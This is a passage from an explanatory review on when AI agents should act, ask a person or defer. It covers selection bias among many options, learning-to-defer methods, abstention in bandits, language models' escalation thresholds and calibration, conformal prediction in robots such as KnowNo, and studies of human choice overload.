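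When many firms would be acceptable, the agent should compare values rather than chances of being right. In the earlier example with 1,000 firms, the top-rated firm had an average estimated value of 4.58 and an average true value of 2.29, in units of €10,000 above an average firm. If the head of purchasing would find a firm worth 2.5 after subtracting the cost of asking, the agent should defer, which is better by €2,100 on average. An agent that doesn't correct its estimate for selection will order from the top-rated firm instead, because 4.58 is higher than 2.5.

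The correction halves every estimate in that example, so acting beats this deferral only if the top estimate is above 5.0. That threshold is the same for ten firms as for 10,000, but a longer list is more likely to contain an estimate above it. With 10,000 firms, the top estimate averages 5.45. More options can therefore be a reason to act, provided the value of deferring stays the same and the errors have thin tails.

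### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Chow's problem takes for granted that somebody wants an answer, but it is often unclear whether an assistant's user wants anything. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a rule for this situation in LookOut, a program that read a user's email and could open the calendar or draft an appointment. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, initially based on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

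Let $b$ be the benefit of acting when the user wants the action, compared with doing nothing, and $h$ the harm of acting when they don't. Acting is better than doing nothing if the probability that the user wants it is above

$$p^* = \frac{h}{h + b}$$

If an unwanted appointment does four times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the threshold for scheduling one is an 80% probability that the user wants it. The threshold rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an interruption then does more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because a missed appointment does more harm.

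Letting the program ask the user first creates two thresholds. A question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action but less helpful than doing what the user wants. Suppose that acting and doing nothing are each worth 1 when they are right and 0 when they are wrong, and that asking is worth 0.8 either way. The program should then do nothing if the probability that the user wants the action is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and 80%, and act if it is above 80%. If the user is busy and asking is worth only 0.6, the program should ask only between 40% and 60%. If asking is worth less than 0.5, it should never ask. LookOut's users could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly.

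An assistant with many possible actions can go wrong if it applies these thresholds to each action separately. Suppose a user certainly wants a meeting, but ten time slots are equally likely. Each has a probability of 10%, which is below the 20% threshold for asking, so the assistant would do nothing. It should first apply the thresholds to whether the user wants a meeting at all, and then decide how to settle the time. Similarly, when LookOut couldn't identify a day and time, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week. Horvitz recommends this kind of response, in which a program does less but does it correctly.

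### Training a system to defer

So far, $p$ and $q$ have been known numbers. In *learning to defer*, a system learns from past cases with known answers, including a person's answers to them. It trains a classifier $h$, which gives the system's own answer, and a rejector $r$, which is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't. For a case $x$ with correct answer $y$ and the person's answer $m$, the loss is

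$$(1-r(x))\,\mathbb{1}[h(x) \ne y] + r(x)\,\mathbb{1}[m \ne y]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The system thus pays for its own errors when it acts and for the person's errors when it defers. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the rule that minimizes the average loss: defer if the person is at least as likely to be right as the system's best answer. This is the earlier threshold with a free question, except that $p$ and $q$ now differ from case to case.

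Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, object to training the classifier first and then comparing its reliability with a separate estimate of the person's, because the classifier can't adapt to the person's strengths and weaknesses. Suppose half of all orders are for ordinary valves and half are for special ones. The person is right about 60% of the ordinary valves and 95% of the special ones. A small classifier could be right about 80% of both kinds, or about 95% of the ordinary ones and 50% of the special ones. Trained alone, it would learn the first pattern, which is more accurate on average. If it then deferred the special orders, the team would be right 87.5% of the time. Training the classifier and the deferral rule together would favor the second pattern, and the team would be right 95% of the time.

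Some systems add deferral to the set of options. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer*, score each possible answer and each expert on the same scale. They penalize each expert for errors and add a fixed penalty for consulting it. Their system can consult several experts about a hard case and fewer about an easy one. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves that if a system may consult only one expert and the fixed penalties are all zero, it should defer when the expert most likely to be right about the case is more likely to be right than the system itself. With many experts, this comparison is subject to the optimizer's curse. Montreuil and colleagues tested their method on two image collections with ten possible labels each, so their results don't show how well it works with hundreds of options.

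### Deferring at the right moment

An agent that takes several steps also has to decide when to defer. Waiting may give it useful information, so Shaikh treats the decision as a stopping problem. In his simulation, the weaker model writes a 40-token answer and updates its estimated chance of success, initially 60%, after each token. The penalty is 1 for an error, 0.15 for handing over to the stronger model, and 0.002 for each token. The stronger model is right 90% of the time.

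A rule that compares handing over now with finishing the answer has a threshold of 0.828 at the first token. The model therefore hands over 62% of tasks almost immediately, before much information is available. The optimal rule also accounts for the information that later tokens could provide. Its threshold stays between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last token, where it jumps to 0.75. Under this rule, the model hands over 40% of tasks instead of 68%, and 96.0% of final answers are correct instead of 93.4%. Both accuracies are inflated because the simulated stronger model does equally well on easy and hard tasks.

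Waiting is cheap in this simulation because an unfinished answer doesn't affect anything else. In medicine, a poor treatment can remove better options. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, compare deferring now with letting the system make one more decision, and take into account that it may defer later. Their system defers if

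$$P\left(V_{\text{wait}} < V_{\text{defer}} - c\right) > \tau$$

where $V_{\text{wait}}$ and $V_{\text{defer}}$ are the long-term values of the two choices, $c$ is the cost of deferring and $\tau$ is a safety threshold. The probability reflects the system's uncertainty about how patients respond to treatment. This rule can call in a doctor before anything has gone wrong. Joshi and colleagues suggest a smaller $c$ in critical care than for a chronic condition, so that the system defers more readily.

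An agent can combine the two approaches by separating steps it can undo from steps it can't. In the flight-rebooking example, the agent can search for replacements as long as that helps, but it should ask for help before it cancels the original booking. The purchasing agent also has a deadline for asking. If the head of purchasing needs four hours to respond, the agent must defer within the first 20 of its 24 hours.

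Deferring one case can also make the next deferral less valuable. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity (the share of healthy scans they correctly judged healthy) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. If $q$ falls by 11 percentage points, so does the threshold for acting. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a person whose accuracy first rises and then falls as they receive more cases. Each deferral after the peak makes the person less reliable for later and perhaps harder cases. The paper's system learns to spread a limited number of deferrals over a working session. The researchers tested it on simulated people whose accuracy curves they chose.

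### Bandits with an abstention option

In one model, the rule for abstaining depends on the number of options. *Asymptotically and Minimax Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Abstention* (Yang, Jin and Tan, 2024) studies a bandit problem with $n$ options in which the agent may abstain from each reward before seeing it. Abstaining gives the agent a fixed *regret* $c$, meaning that it ends up $c$ worse off than if it had taken the best option. The agent still observes the reward it would have received, so it can learn about an option while fixing its regret at $c$.

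If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1, their algorithm abstains in round $t$ whenever

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{t}} \ge c, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad t \le \frac{n}{c^2}$$

With $c = 0.1$, the agent abstains for the first 1,000 rounds if it has ten options and for the first 100,000 rounds if it has 1,000 options. With more options, it observes each one less often, so it needs the protection of abstaining for longer. After that, it abstains only when it tries an option that is very probably more than $c$ worse than another. Yang and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, no algorithm has a lower worst-case total regret.

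In the long run, an agent that can abstain must still try each inferior option about as often as one that can't, but it loses less on each trial. If it abstains while trying an option that is 0.5 worse than the best, it loses only 0.1 instead of 0.5.

If abstaining gives a fixed reward instead of a fixed regret, the abstention rule does not depend on the number of options. The agent abstains whenever the average reward it has observed from its chosen option is no higher than the fixed reward. It can make this comparison without knowing how good the best option is, whereas a fixed regret is defined relative to the best option.

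This model doesn't fit an agent that learns nothing when it abstains. If the purchasing agent places no order, it doesn't find out whether the supplier would have delivered. Yang and colleagues note that abstaining without an observation amounts to skipping a round. The purchasing agent could fit their model more closely by ordering with a paid right of return, which limits its loss and still lets it see how the supplier performs.

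### The thresholds of language models

Agents built on language models usually have no explicit threshold, but researchers can infer one from their behavior. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on recorded human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a human.

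DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju separated each model's threshold from its confidence by supplying the accuracy in the prompt. For example, a prompt might say that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. The last column of this table gives the cost ratio that would justify each threshold under Chow's rule.

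| Model | Implicit threshold | Error would have to cost as much as |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 escalations |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 escalations |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 escalations |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 escalations |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 escalations |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 escalations |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% | No finite number |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | No finite number |

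A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts didn't state any costs. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would make its agent escalate much less readily, even with the same instructions. Larger models weren't consistently more or less cautious.

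The models also misjudged their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy figure, measured how often each model escalated, and found the stated accuracy that would have produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, the models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. If a model overestimates its accuracy by 20 percentage points, a 75% threshold lets it act whenever its true accuracy is above 55%.

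An average can hide such errors. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate was 80% and its accuracy was 78%, but in individual conditions its self-estimates were as much as 38 points too low (for loans) or 27 points too high (for toxic comments). No single threshold can correct errors in both directions. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) found that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and that separate thresholds for different classes gave better results on remote-sensing images. Whoever sets separate thresholds must first learn which way the errors go in each class.

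DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next tried to get the models to use a chosen threshold. They told the models that an error was four times as bad as an escalation, which makes 75% the right threshold, and also let them reason for longer. The table shows how often two models chose correctly between implementing and escalating.

| Prompt, with accuracy supplied | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
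| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs hardly helped Qwen3.5-9B unless it could also reason about them. Reasoning alone improved its predictions but made it escalate less, so its choices between implementing and escalating were no better.

Fine-tuning worked best. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the prompt, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and comparing the result with the cost of escalating. With the original wording of the costs, the trained model then chose correctly in 100% of cases, including those about films, which were not in its training data. Without an accuracy figure in the prompt, this fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it had not learned to estimate $p$ and made up an accuracy,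 typically between 75% and 85%. That was good enough for extreme cost ratios, but at a ratio of four, where the exact figure matters, the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

The experiment provides little evidence about large option sets, because every task had two possible answers. It also counted the human's recorded decision as correct, so $q$ was 1. An agent choosing among 1,000 suppliers would have to estimate a much lower $p$ and allow for the chance that a person would also choose badly.

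### Unknown costs and severe errors

Sometimes nobody can state the cost ratio, for instance when errors injure people and questions take up working time. Franc and colleagues describe two alternatives. The designer can limit the average risk of the cases the agent decides and let it decide as many as possible, or fix the share of cases it must decide and minimize that average risk. Both result in a threshold on the risk of each case. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) similarly limits how often the system may reject cases, so that nobody has to state the costs.

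Limiting how many questions an agent can ask implicitly sets a price on each one. Suppose the head of purchasing can review only 20 of 200 monthly orders. If all errors cost the same, the agent should send the 20 with the largest $q - p$, because review reduces the chance of an error most for those orders. If the smallest $q - p$ among the 20 is 0.08 and an error costs €20,000, the company is treating a question as if it cost about €1,600.

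A limit on average risk can permit dangerous individual decisions. Suppose 190 orders each have a 0.5% chance of being wrong and ten have a 10% chance. The average is 0.975%, so an agent with a 1% limit may place all 200. If the ten risky orders are for oxygen valves, the company needs a limit on the risk of each order.

Rare disasters are also difficult to handle with expected costs. Suppose an error usually costs €20,000 but has a 1% chance of costing €10 million. The expected cost of an error is then about €120,000. If the agent can ask a person who is always right, at €1,000 per question, the threshold for acting rises from 0.95 to 0.992. That rise depends on the 1% figure, which may be little more than a guess. At 0.1%, the threshold would be about 0.967.

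As errors become more severe, the cost of asking matters less and the threshold for deferring approaches $q$, the probability that the person is right. The agent should then leave the choice to whoever is more reliable. But if the agent is right 95% of the time and the person 90%, the agent would act under this rule however severe an error would be. Abstaining may be the only safe response. If an error costs €10 million and placing no order costs €50,000, the agent should act only if it is more than 99.5% likely to be right. To be 95% confident that the agent is that reliable, the company would need about 600 similar past decisions without an error.

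For such cases, a designer can forbid any action if the upper end of its estimated chance of severe harm exceeds a fixed limit. This avoids having to assign a numerical value to the harm, but somebody still has to choose the limit, and a very low limit may rule out every useful action and even the default. For a driverless car on a highway, continuing, stopping and waiting for a remote operator may all exceed the risk limit, and the car then has to take the least dangerous of the three.

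## How can an agent tell that its evaluation is unreliable?

The purchasing agent can apply a threshold of 85% only if it has a good estimate of $p$, its own chance of being right. An estimate is *calibrated* if it matches how often the agent is right, so that 85% of the orders it places with 85% confidence turn out well. A useful estimate must also be higher when the agent is right than when it is wrong. If exactly one of 1,000 firms is right and the agent gives each a 0.1% chance, its estimates are perfectly calibrated but don't help it choose.

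### Four signals of an unreliable evaluation

The simplest signal is the confidence a language model states when the agent's designer asks how sure it is. This works with any model and takes almost no extra computation. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) surveys such methods and reports that models tend to give high, round figures, which can shift toward what the user seems to want. Lin, Lan and colleagues, who wrote the paper, also tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. Stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step number alone, and averaging over all steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task. A model choosing among 1,000 suppliers may also state 90% confidence after seriously comparing only a handful.

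A second signal is the margin between the probabilities that the model gives its top two options, though many commercial services don't provide these probabilities. Margins also tend to shrink as options are added, so a minimum margin chosen for ten firms could make the agent defer almost every time it faces 1,000. A small margin is harmless if the top two firms are equally good. Errors in the data can also produce a large margin, as when a misplaced decimal point makes one firm look a hundred times cheaper.

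The agent can also repeat the evaluation, perhaps with the options in a different order, and see whether its choice changes. If it picks a different firm whenever someone shuffles the list, its choice probably depends on position. This takes a full evaluation per run, and it misses any error that recurs in every run, such as using last year's steel price. In a large set, a few runs provide little information about most options. An option that the model picks 2% of the time has a 67% chance of never appearing in 20 runs. Disagreement can be harmless if the different choices have the same effect. Lin, Lan and colleagues point out that this is hard to judge for actions, because two different database queries can return the same result, while two identical calls can return different results if something has changed in between.

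Finally, a designer can train a separate estimator on past decisions with known outcomes to predict whether a new one will succeed. The estimator can use margins, disagreement or the language model's internal activations, and can correct a consistent bias such as overconfidence. But an estimator trained on lists of 20 firms may be wrong about lists of 1,000. Lin, Lan and colleagues found no study of whether estimators trained on factual questions can predict which actions are correct in long tasks with tools.

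All four signals can fail when a filter has dropped the right option, because the agent may choose just as confidently and consistently among the wrong ones.

### From past cases to a prediction set

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns any score, even a badly calibrated one, into a *prediction set*, a list of options that contains the right one with a probability chosen in advance. The method needs a calibration set of past cases with known answers.

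Suppose the company knows the right firm for 19 past orders and wants prediction sets that contain the right firm 90% of the time. It looks up the probability that the agent gave to the right firm in each order. The three lowest of these 19 probabilities are 0.03, 0.12 and 0.20. The company takes the second lowest, 0.12, as its threshold. For each new order, the prediction set then contains every firm to which the agent gives a probability of at least 0.12.

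- For one new order, the agent gives firm A 0.91 and no other firm more than 0.05. The set contains only A.
- For another, it gives A 0.55, B 0.25, C 0.14 and D 0.06. The set contains A, B and C.

The method works because, if the new order is like the 19 old ones, the right firm's probability is equally likely to rank anywhere among all 20 probabilities. It falls below the threshold only if it ranks in the lowest two, which happens 10% of the time.

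In general, let $f(x)_y$ be the score that the agent gives option $y$ in case $x$, and let $\epsilon$ be the acceptable error rate. For each of $N$ calibration cases with right answer $y_i$, the designer computes $\kappa_i = 1 - f(x_i)_{y_i}$, and then takes the $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$-th smallest of these numbers as $\hat q$. The prediction set and its guarantee are

$$C(x) = \{y : f(x)_y \ge 1 - \hat q\}, \qquad P(y_{\text{right}} \in C(x)) \ge 1-\epsilon$$

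In the example, $\hat q$ is 0.88, the 18th smallest of 19 numbers. The guarantee holds no matter how poor the scores are, but poor scores make the prediction sets larger. If the agent scored 1,000 firms at random, a 90% prediction set would contain about 900 of them.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the company might have collected. With only 19 cases, there is about an 8% chance that the threshold's sets will contain the right option less than 80% of the time. A stricter target of 99% needs at least 99 cases, because with fewer the prediction set must include every option, and a target of 99.999% needs at least 99,999.

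### KnowNo, a robot that asks for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method that uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should consult a person. In one example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, labeled A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here". Each option's score is the probability the model gives its letter. Scoring the full descriptions instead would introduce a bias, because their probabilities depend on their length.

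The researchers calibrated the threshold on 400 scenarios, which took 1.5 to 4 hours to label. If the prediction set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose from the set. The person supplies the action if the answer is E, and stops the robot if the right option isn't in the set. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes this as bounding the risk of failure without verifying individual actions.

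The table shows results from two tests on physical robots, using Google's PaLM-2L model. The target success rate was 75% for sorting toy food and 85% for the kitchen tasks. The uncalibrated method adds options, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches a threshold. The researchers chose that threshold to match KnowNo's success rate.

| Test | Method | Correct plans | Average set size | Steps with a help request |
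|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | KnowNo | 76% | 1.72 | 58% |
| | Uncalibrated | 76% | 2.04 | 72% |
| | Never asks | 41% | – | 0% |
| Office kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 2.22 | 67% |
| | Uncalibrated | 87% | 2.38 | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | – | 0% |

KnowNo met its targets with less help than the uncalibrated method, but it often asked for it. In the sorting test, it asked at least once in 92% of trials. With GPT-3.5, which favored the letters D and E over A and B, it still reached the kitchen target but asked for help 86% of the time.

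Ren and colleagues also tried two of the simpler signals in simulation. Asking the model whether it was certain worked well at some success rates, but the user couldn't choose the error rate. Running the model 20 times with different examples in the prompt could also work well, but in some scenarios no run produced the right option.

### Later versions

KnowNo limits how often the robot fails but not how often it asks for help. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) limits both. Its method tries many combinations of the threshold and a setting that makes the model's probabilities more or less extreme, and keeps only those for which a statistical test on the calibration cases shows that both rates are below their limits. In a simulation where a robot car had to guess which of five narrow hallways another car would take,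 this method asked for help in 27% of trials and KnowNo in 58%, with success rates of 86% and 87%. On a physical sorting task, the help rates were closer, at 87% and 98%.

Sometimes no combination passes, because the model isn't good enough to meet both limits. The limit on help requests is also weaker in tasks with several steps, because one wrong action can take the robot into situations unlike the calibration cases. If the limits are 15% for failures and 30% for help requests, the method guarantees only that the robot asks for help in at most 45% of these tasks.

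Other successors try to shrink the sets or improve the scores. *LBAP* (2024) adds an estimate of whether each action is feasible, and *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model for use with conformal prediction. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), a system that translates instructions into formal logic, consults a second model before it asks a person, and keeps only the options in both models' sets. This shortens the list but loses the right option if either set lacks it. If each set misses it 5% of the time, the combined set can miss it up to 10% of the time, so each model needs a stricter error target.

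### The guarantee in large action spaces

KnowNo can choose the right action only if the language model has listed it as a candidate. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) tested this with teams of household robots. Each robot had 28 possible actions, so a team of $N$ robots had $28^N$ joint actions. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 to write four joint actions at each step and checked whether at least one was valid.

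| Robots | Joint actions | Steps with a valid candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 95% |
| 2 | 784 | 85% |
| 3 | 21,952 | 48% |
| 10 | About $3 \times 10^{14}$ | 20% |

Asking for more candidates hardly helped. With three robots, a list of ten candidates included a valid one in 48% of steps, the same as a list of four. A "not listed" option can preserve the formal guarantee, but with ten robots it would be correct in 80% of steps, and a person would have to work out the joint action each time.

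Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by having the robots choose one after another, each taking account of the earlier choices. A team of 15 then has to score 420 options per step instead of $5 \times 10^{21}$. With a target of 90%, 94.6% of the plans were correct and the robots needed help with only 4.4% of decisions. In a test with two robots and the small model Llama-3-8b, the robots asked for help 13.4% of the time when scoring all 784 joint actions, and 1.4% of the time when choosing in turn. This works because a joint action consists of separate parts, but a choice of one supplier from 1,000 doesn't divide in the same way.

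The calibration cases must also resemble the cases the agent will face. Suppose the 19 past orders all came from registers of 20 firms. On a register of 1,000, the agent may spread its probabilities so thinly that the right firm gets 0.01, far below the threshold of 0.12. The company would need to recalibrate on registers of about 1,000 firms.

Even with suitable calibration cases, the coverage is only an average across orders. Suppose 90% of orders are for ordinary valves and 10% are for oxygen valves. If the prediction set contains the right firm for 98% of the ordinary valve orders but only 18% of the oxygen valve orders, overall coverage is still 90%. The company can calibrate separately for oxygen valves if it has enough past orders for them.

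The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the agent is wrong when it acts alone. In the kitchen test, KnowNo's plans were wrong in 13% of trials, and it acted alone in 33%. If all the errors occurred when it acted alone, 39% of its plans in those trials were wrong.

Errors also accumulate over a task. Lin, Lan and colleagues calculate that an agent with an independent 99% chance of getting each step right completes 90% of ten-step tasks without an error, but only 37% of hundred-step tasks. If the steps aren't independent, even perfectly calibrated estimates for each step don't give the chance of completing the whole task. Suppose a task has two steps, and each succeeds half the time. Multiplying the two chances gives 25%, but the true chance is 50% if the steps always succeed or fail together, and zero if one succeeds only when the other fails. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation,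 Lin, Lan and colleagues found that errors tended to occur together, so multiplying made the agents look less reliable than they were.

KnowNo calibrates on whole tasks, so it doesn't need to multiply the coverage rates of individual steps. It scores each calibration task by the lowest probability the model gave to a right action at any step. The resulting threshold covers the whole task, whether or not errors at different steps are independent. But longer tasks have more chances of a low score, which lowers the threshold, enlarges the prediction sets and makes the robot ask for help more often. If errors are independent, 90% coverage of a ten-step task requires about 99% coverage at each step.

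### When the prediction set is too long to be useful

A prediction set of 300 firms is a clear sign that the purchasing agent shouldn't rely on its favorite. But the head of purchasing would need 50 hours to check all 300 for ten minutes each. Ren and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the person always picks the right option when it is in the set, which is plausible for the sets of about two options in their robot tests. If the right firm is in 90% of the sets but the person picks it out of 300 only half the time, they order from it only 45% of the time.

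A long set can also mean that many options are good. When someone asks for a soda and the table has a Coke and a Sprite, either will do. Ren and colleagues extend their guarantee to such cases by requiring only that the set contain at least one acceptable option. But if both drinks are in the set, the robot still asks. A purchasing agent that followed this rule would ask about almost every order that several firms could suitably fill. Lidard and colleagues' method partly avoids such questions by asking only when the possible intentions call for different actions. If a carrot could count as a vegetable or as produce, and both go in the same bin, the robot doesn't need to know which the person meant.

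If the firms on a long list do differ, the agent can shorten the list by asking a clarifying question, such as whether the valves need a certain certificate. Lowering the coverage target would also shorten the list, but it would raise the risk of leaving out the right firm.

### Handing over in the middle of an answer

Conformal prediction judges a finished set of scores, whereas Shaikh's model of handing over, introduced in the previous section, updates its estimate while the weaker model is still writing. The estimate $B_t$ is the chance, after $t$ tokens, that the finished answer will be right. Each token comes with a signal $e_t$, such as how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. If $f_1(e)$ and $f_0(e)$ are how common a signal is in answers that turn out right and wrong, the update is

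$$\log\frac{B_t}{1-B_t} = \log\frac{B_{t-1}}{1-B_{t-1}} + \log\frac{f_1(e_t)}{f_0(e_t)}$$

For example, if the estimate is 60% and the next signal is twice as common in wrong answers as in right ones, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.75 and the estimate falls to 43%. The system has to learn $f_1$ and $f_0$ from past answers with known results. The update assumes that the signals are independent given whether the answer is right. Real tokens are related, so the formula can count the same evidence more than once.

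Shaikh proves that, under this assumption, the best policy sets a threshold for each step and hands over when $B_t$ is at or below it. The thresholds depend on the costs and don't have to rise steadily. When Shaikh raised the penalty per token in the simulation from 0.002 to 0.02, the threshold was close to 100% for the first 20 tokens, fell to about 20% near token 37, and then rose again.

In practice, the system has only a fitted estimate $\hat B_t$ instead of the best possible estimate $B_t$. If an error costs $L$ and the threshold is where finishing the answer and handing over cost the same, the average excess cost of using the fitted estimate is at most

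$$L\,\mathbb{E}\big[|B_t - \hat B_t|\big]$$

If an error costs €20,000 and the estimates are off by five percentage points on average, misestimates add at most €1,000 per decision when the threshold is right. When the threshold is wrong, even a small misestimate can cost much more. In Shaikh's example, the threshold should be 75% but someone has set it at 50%. If the model estimates a 51% chance of being right when the true chance is 49%, it keeps a task that it should hand over. The expected extra cost is 26% of the cost of an error, or €5,200.

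Nobody can observe $B_t$ directly, but the bound gets smaller as the fitted estimate's Brier score falls. This score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Shaikh prefers it to a test of calibration alone, which an estimator could pass by assigning every task the average success rate.

The most harmful cases occur when a wrong answer shows the signals of a right one. Shaikh simulated this by giving 30% of the failing answers signals typical of successful ones. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the model handed over fewer tasks (37% instead of 47%) when it needed more help. No threshold on the same signals can separate these wrong answers from right ones, so Shaikh suggests also comparing answers from different models.

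Shaikh then tested a simplified version on 257 short programming tasks, with Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B backed by the 7B version. The smaller model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the larger one 80.9%. The larger model solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the smaller one failed, so perfect handovers would have raised the total to only 83.3%. The estimate became more accurate as the answer progressed. At the start, it was higher for a successful answer than for a failed one in 51% of pairs, which is about chance. By the end, this had risen to 76%.

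With a threshold of 50%, the smaller model handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer. The pair solved 74.7% of the tasks and generated slightly fewer tokens than the smaller model alone, because stopping failing answers early offset the tokens the larger model added. Waiting for complete answers before handing over solved 75% of the tasks but took 41% more tokens than the smaller model alone. These comparisons count every token equally, although the larger model has almost five times as many parameters and needs more computation per token. Shaikh used one constant threshold, not the optimal schedule, and tested only one pair of models on one set of tasks.

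## What do people do when they have too many options?

An agent that defers passes its choice to a person, who may find a long list just as hard to evaluate. Psychologists and economists have studied how people choose from many options, mostly using groceries and small sums of money. They still disagree about how often having more options leads people to choose nothing, and why.

### Jam and chocolate

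In 2000 the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published the experiment that started the modern debate. They set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store, sometimes with six exotic jams and sometimes with 24. Everyone who stopped got a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand. The larger display attracted 60% of passing shoppers and the smaller one 40%. But only 3% of those who stopped at the larger display bought jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one.

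In another of Iyengar and Lepper's experiments, people chose from either six or 30 chocolates. Those with 30 enjoyed choosing more but also found it harder and more frustrating. They rated the chocolate they picked 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 among those with six. Afterward, only 12% of those with 30 took a box of chocolates instead of money as payment, compared with 48% of those with six. In a separate experiment, people wrote worse essays when they had more topics to choose from.

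A shopper who leaves without jam has taken the default, which is different from choosing badly or being unhappy with a choice. A head of purchasing who faces 1,000 valve suppliers might place no order, order from a mediocre firm, or order from the best firm and then worry about it. Placing no order stops the production line, and ordering from a mediocre firm costs the company money, but the worry may do no harm. Many psychologists call all three effects choice overload, but here the term still means only taking the default more often when there are more options.

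### Two meta-analyses

Attempts to repeat the famous results failed. Benjamin Scheibehenne repeated the jam study with 504 shoppers in an upscale German supermarket and found no overload. Similar experiments with chocolates and jelly beans found none either. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) then combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants in total. The small sets averaged seven options and the large ones 34.

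Each result is the difference between the large-set and small-set groups in standard deviations, with positive numbers meaning that the larger set did harm. The original jam study's result was 0.77. The average across all the experiments was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12.

The average effect was near zero, but the effect varied between experiments. After allowing for chance, Scheibehenne and colleagues estimated that the true effects had a variance of 0.12, so about 95% of them would lie between −0.66 and 0.70. Dropping the six highest and six lowest results, which showed large effects in opposite directions, removed most of the unexplained variation and barely changed the average.

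Across the experiments, people who knew the products well or had clear preferences did better with larger sets. Published experiments showed more overload than unpublished ones, and early experiments showed more than later ones, which suggests that striking results were easier to publish at first. The size of the large set made no consistent difference.

Five years later, Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analyzed 99 experiments and found a significant overall effect once they took the circumstances into account. They identified four conditions that make overload more likely:

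- The decision is difficult, for example because time is short.
- The options are complex or hard to compare.
- People are unsure what they want.
- People aren't committed to choosing anything.

Some of the experiments in the earlier meta-analysis fit this list. With pencils that differed in only one attribute, the effect of a larger set was −0.12, but with six attributes it was 0.81. For people choosing chocolates it was 0.08 without time pressure and 1.21 with it, though each of those conditions had only 21 participants. This makes the two meta-analyses easier to reconcile, since an effect that occurs only under certain conditions can average out to zero. The valve order has a deadline and many similar suppliers, but the buyer is committed to placing it.

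### How an ordinary test can miss overload

The usual test for choice overload compares how often people take the default from one small set and one large set. Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2026), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, argue that this test is too strict. Without overload, people should take the default much less often from the large set, because it is more likely to contain something they like.

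The jam study illustrates how the usual test can miss choice overload. About 12% of shoppers who walked past the table bought a jam when there were six. If each jam had the same independent chance of appealing to a shopper, $1 - 0.88^4$, or about 40%, should have bought one when there were 24. Overload could have cut that to 13% without the usual test detecting it.

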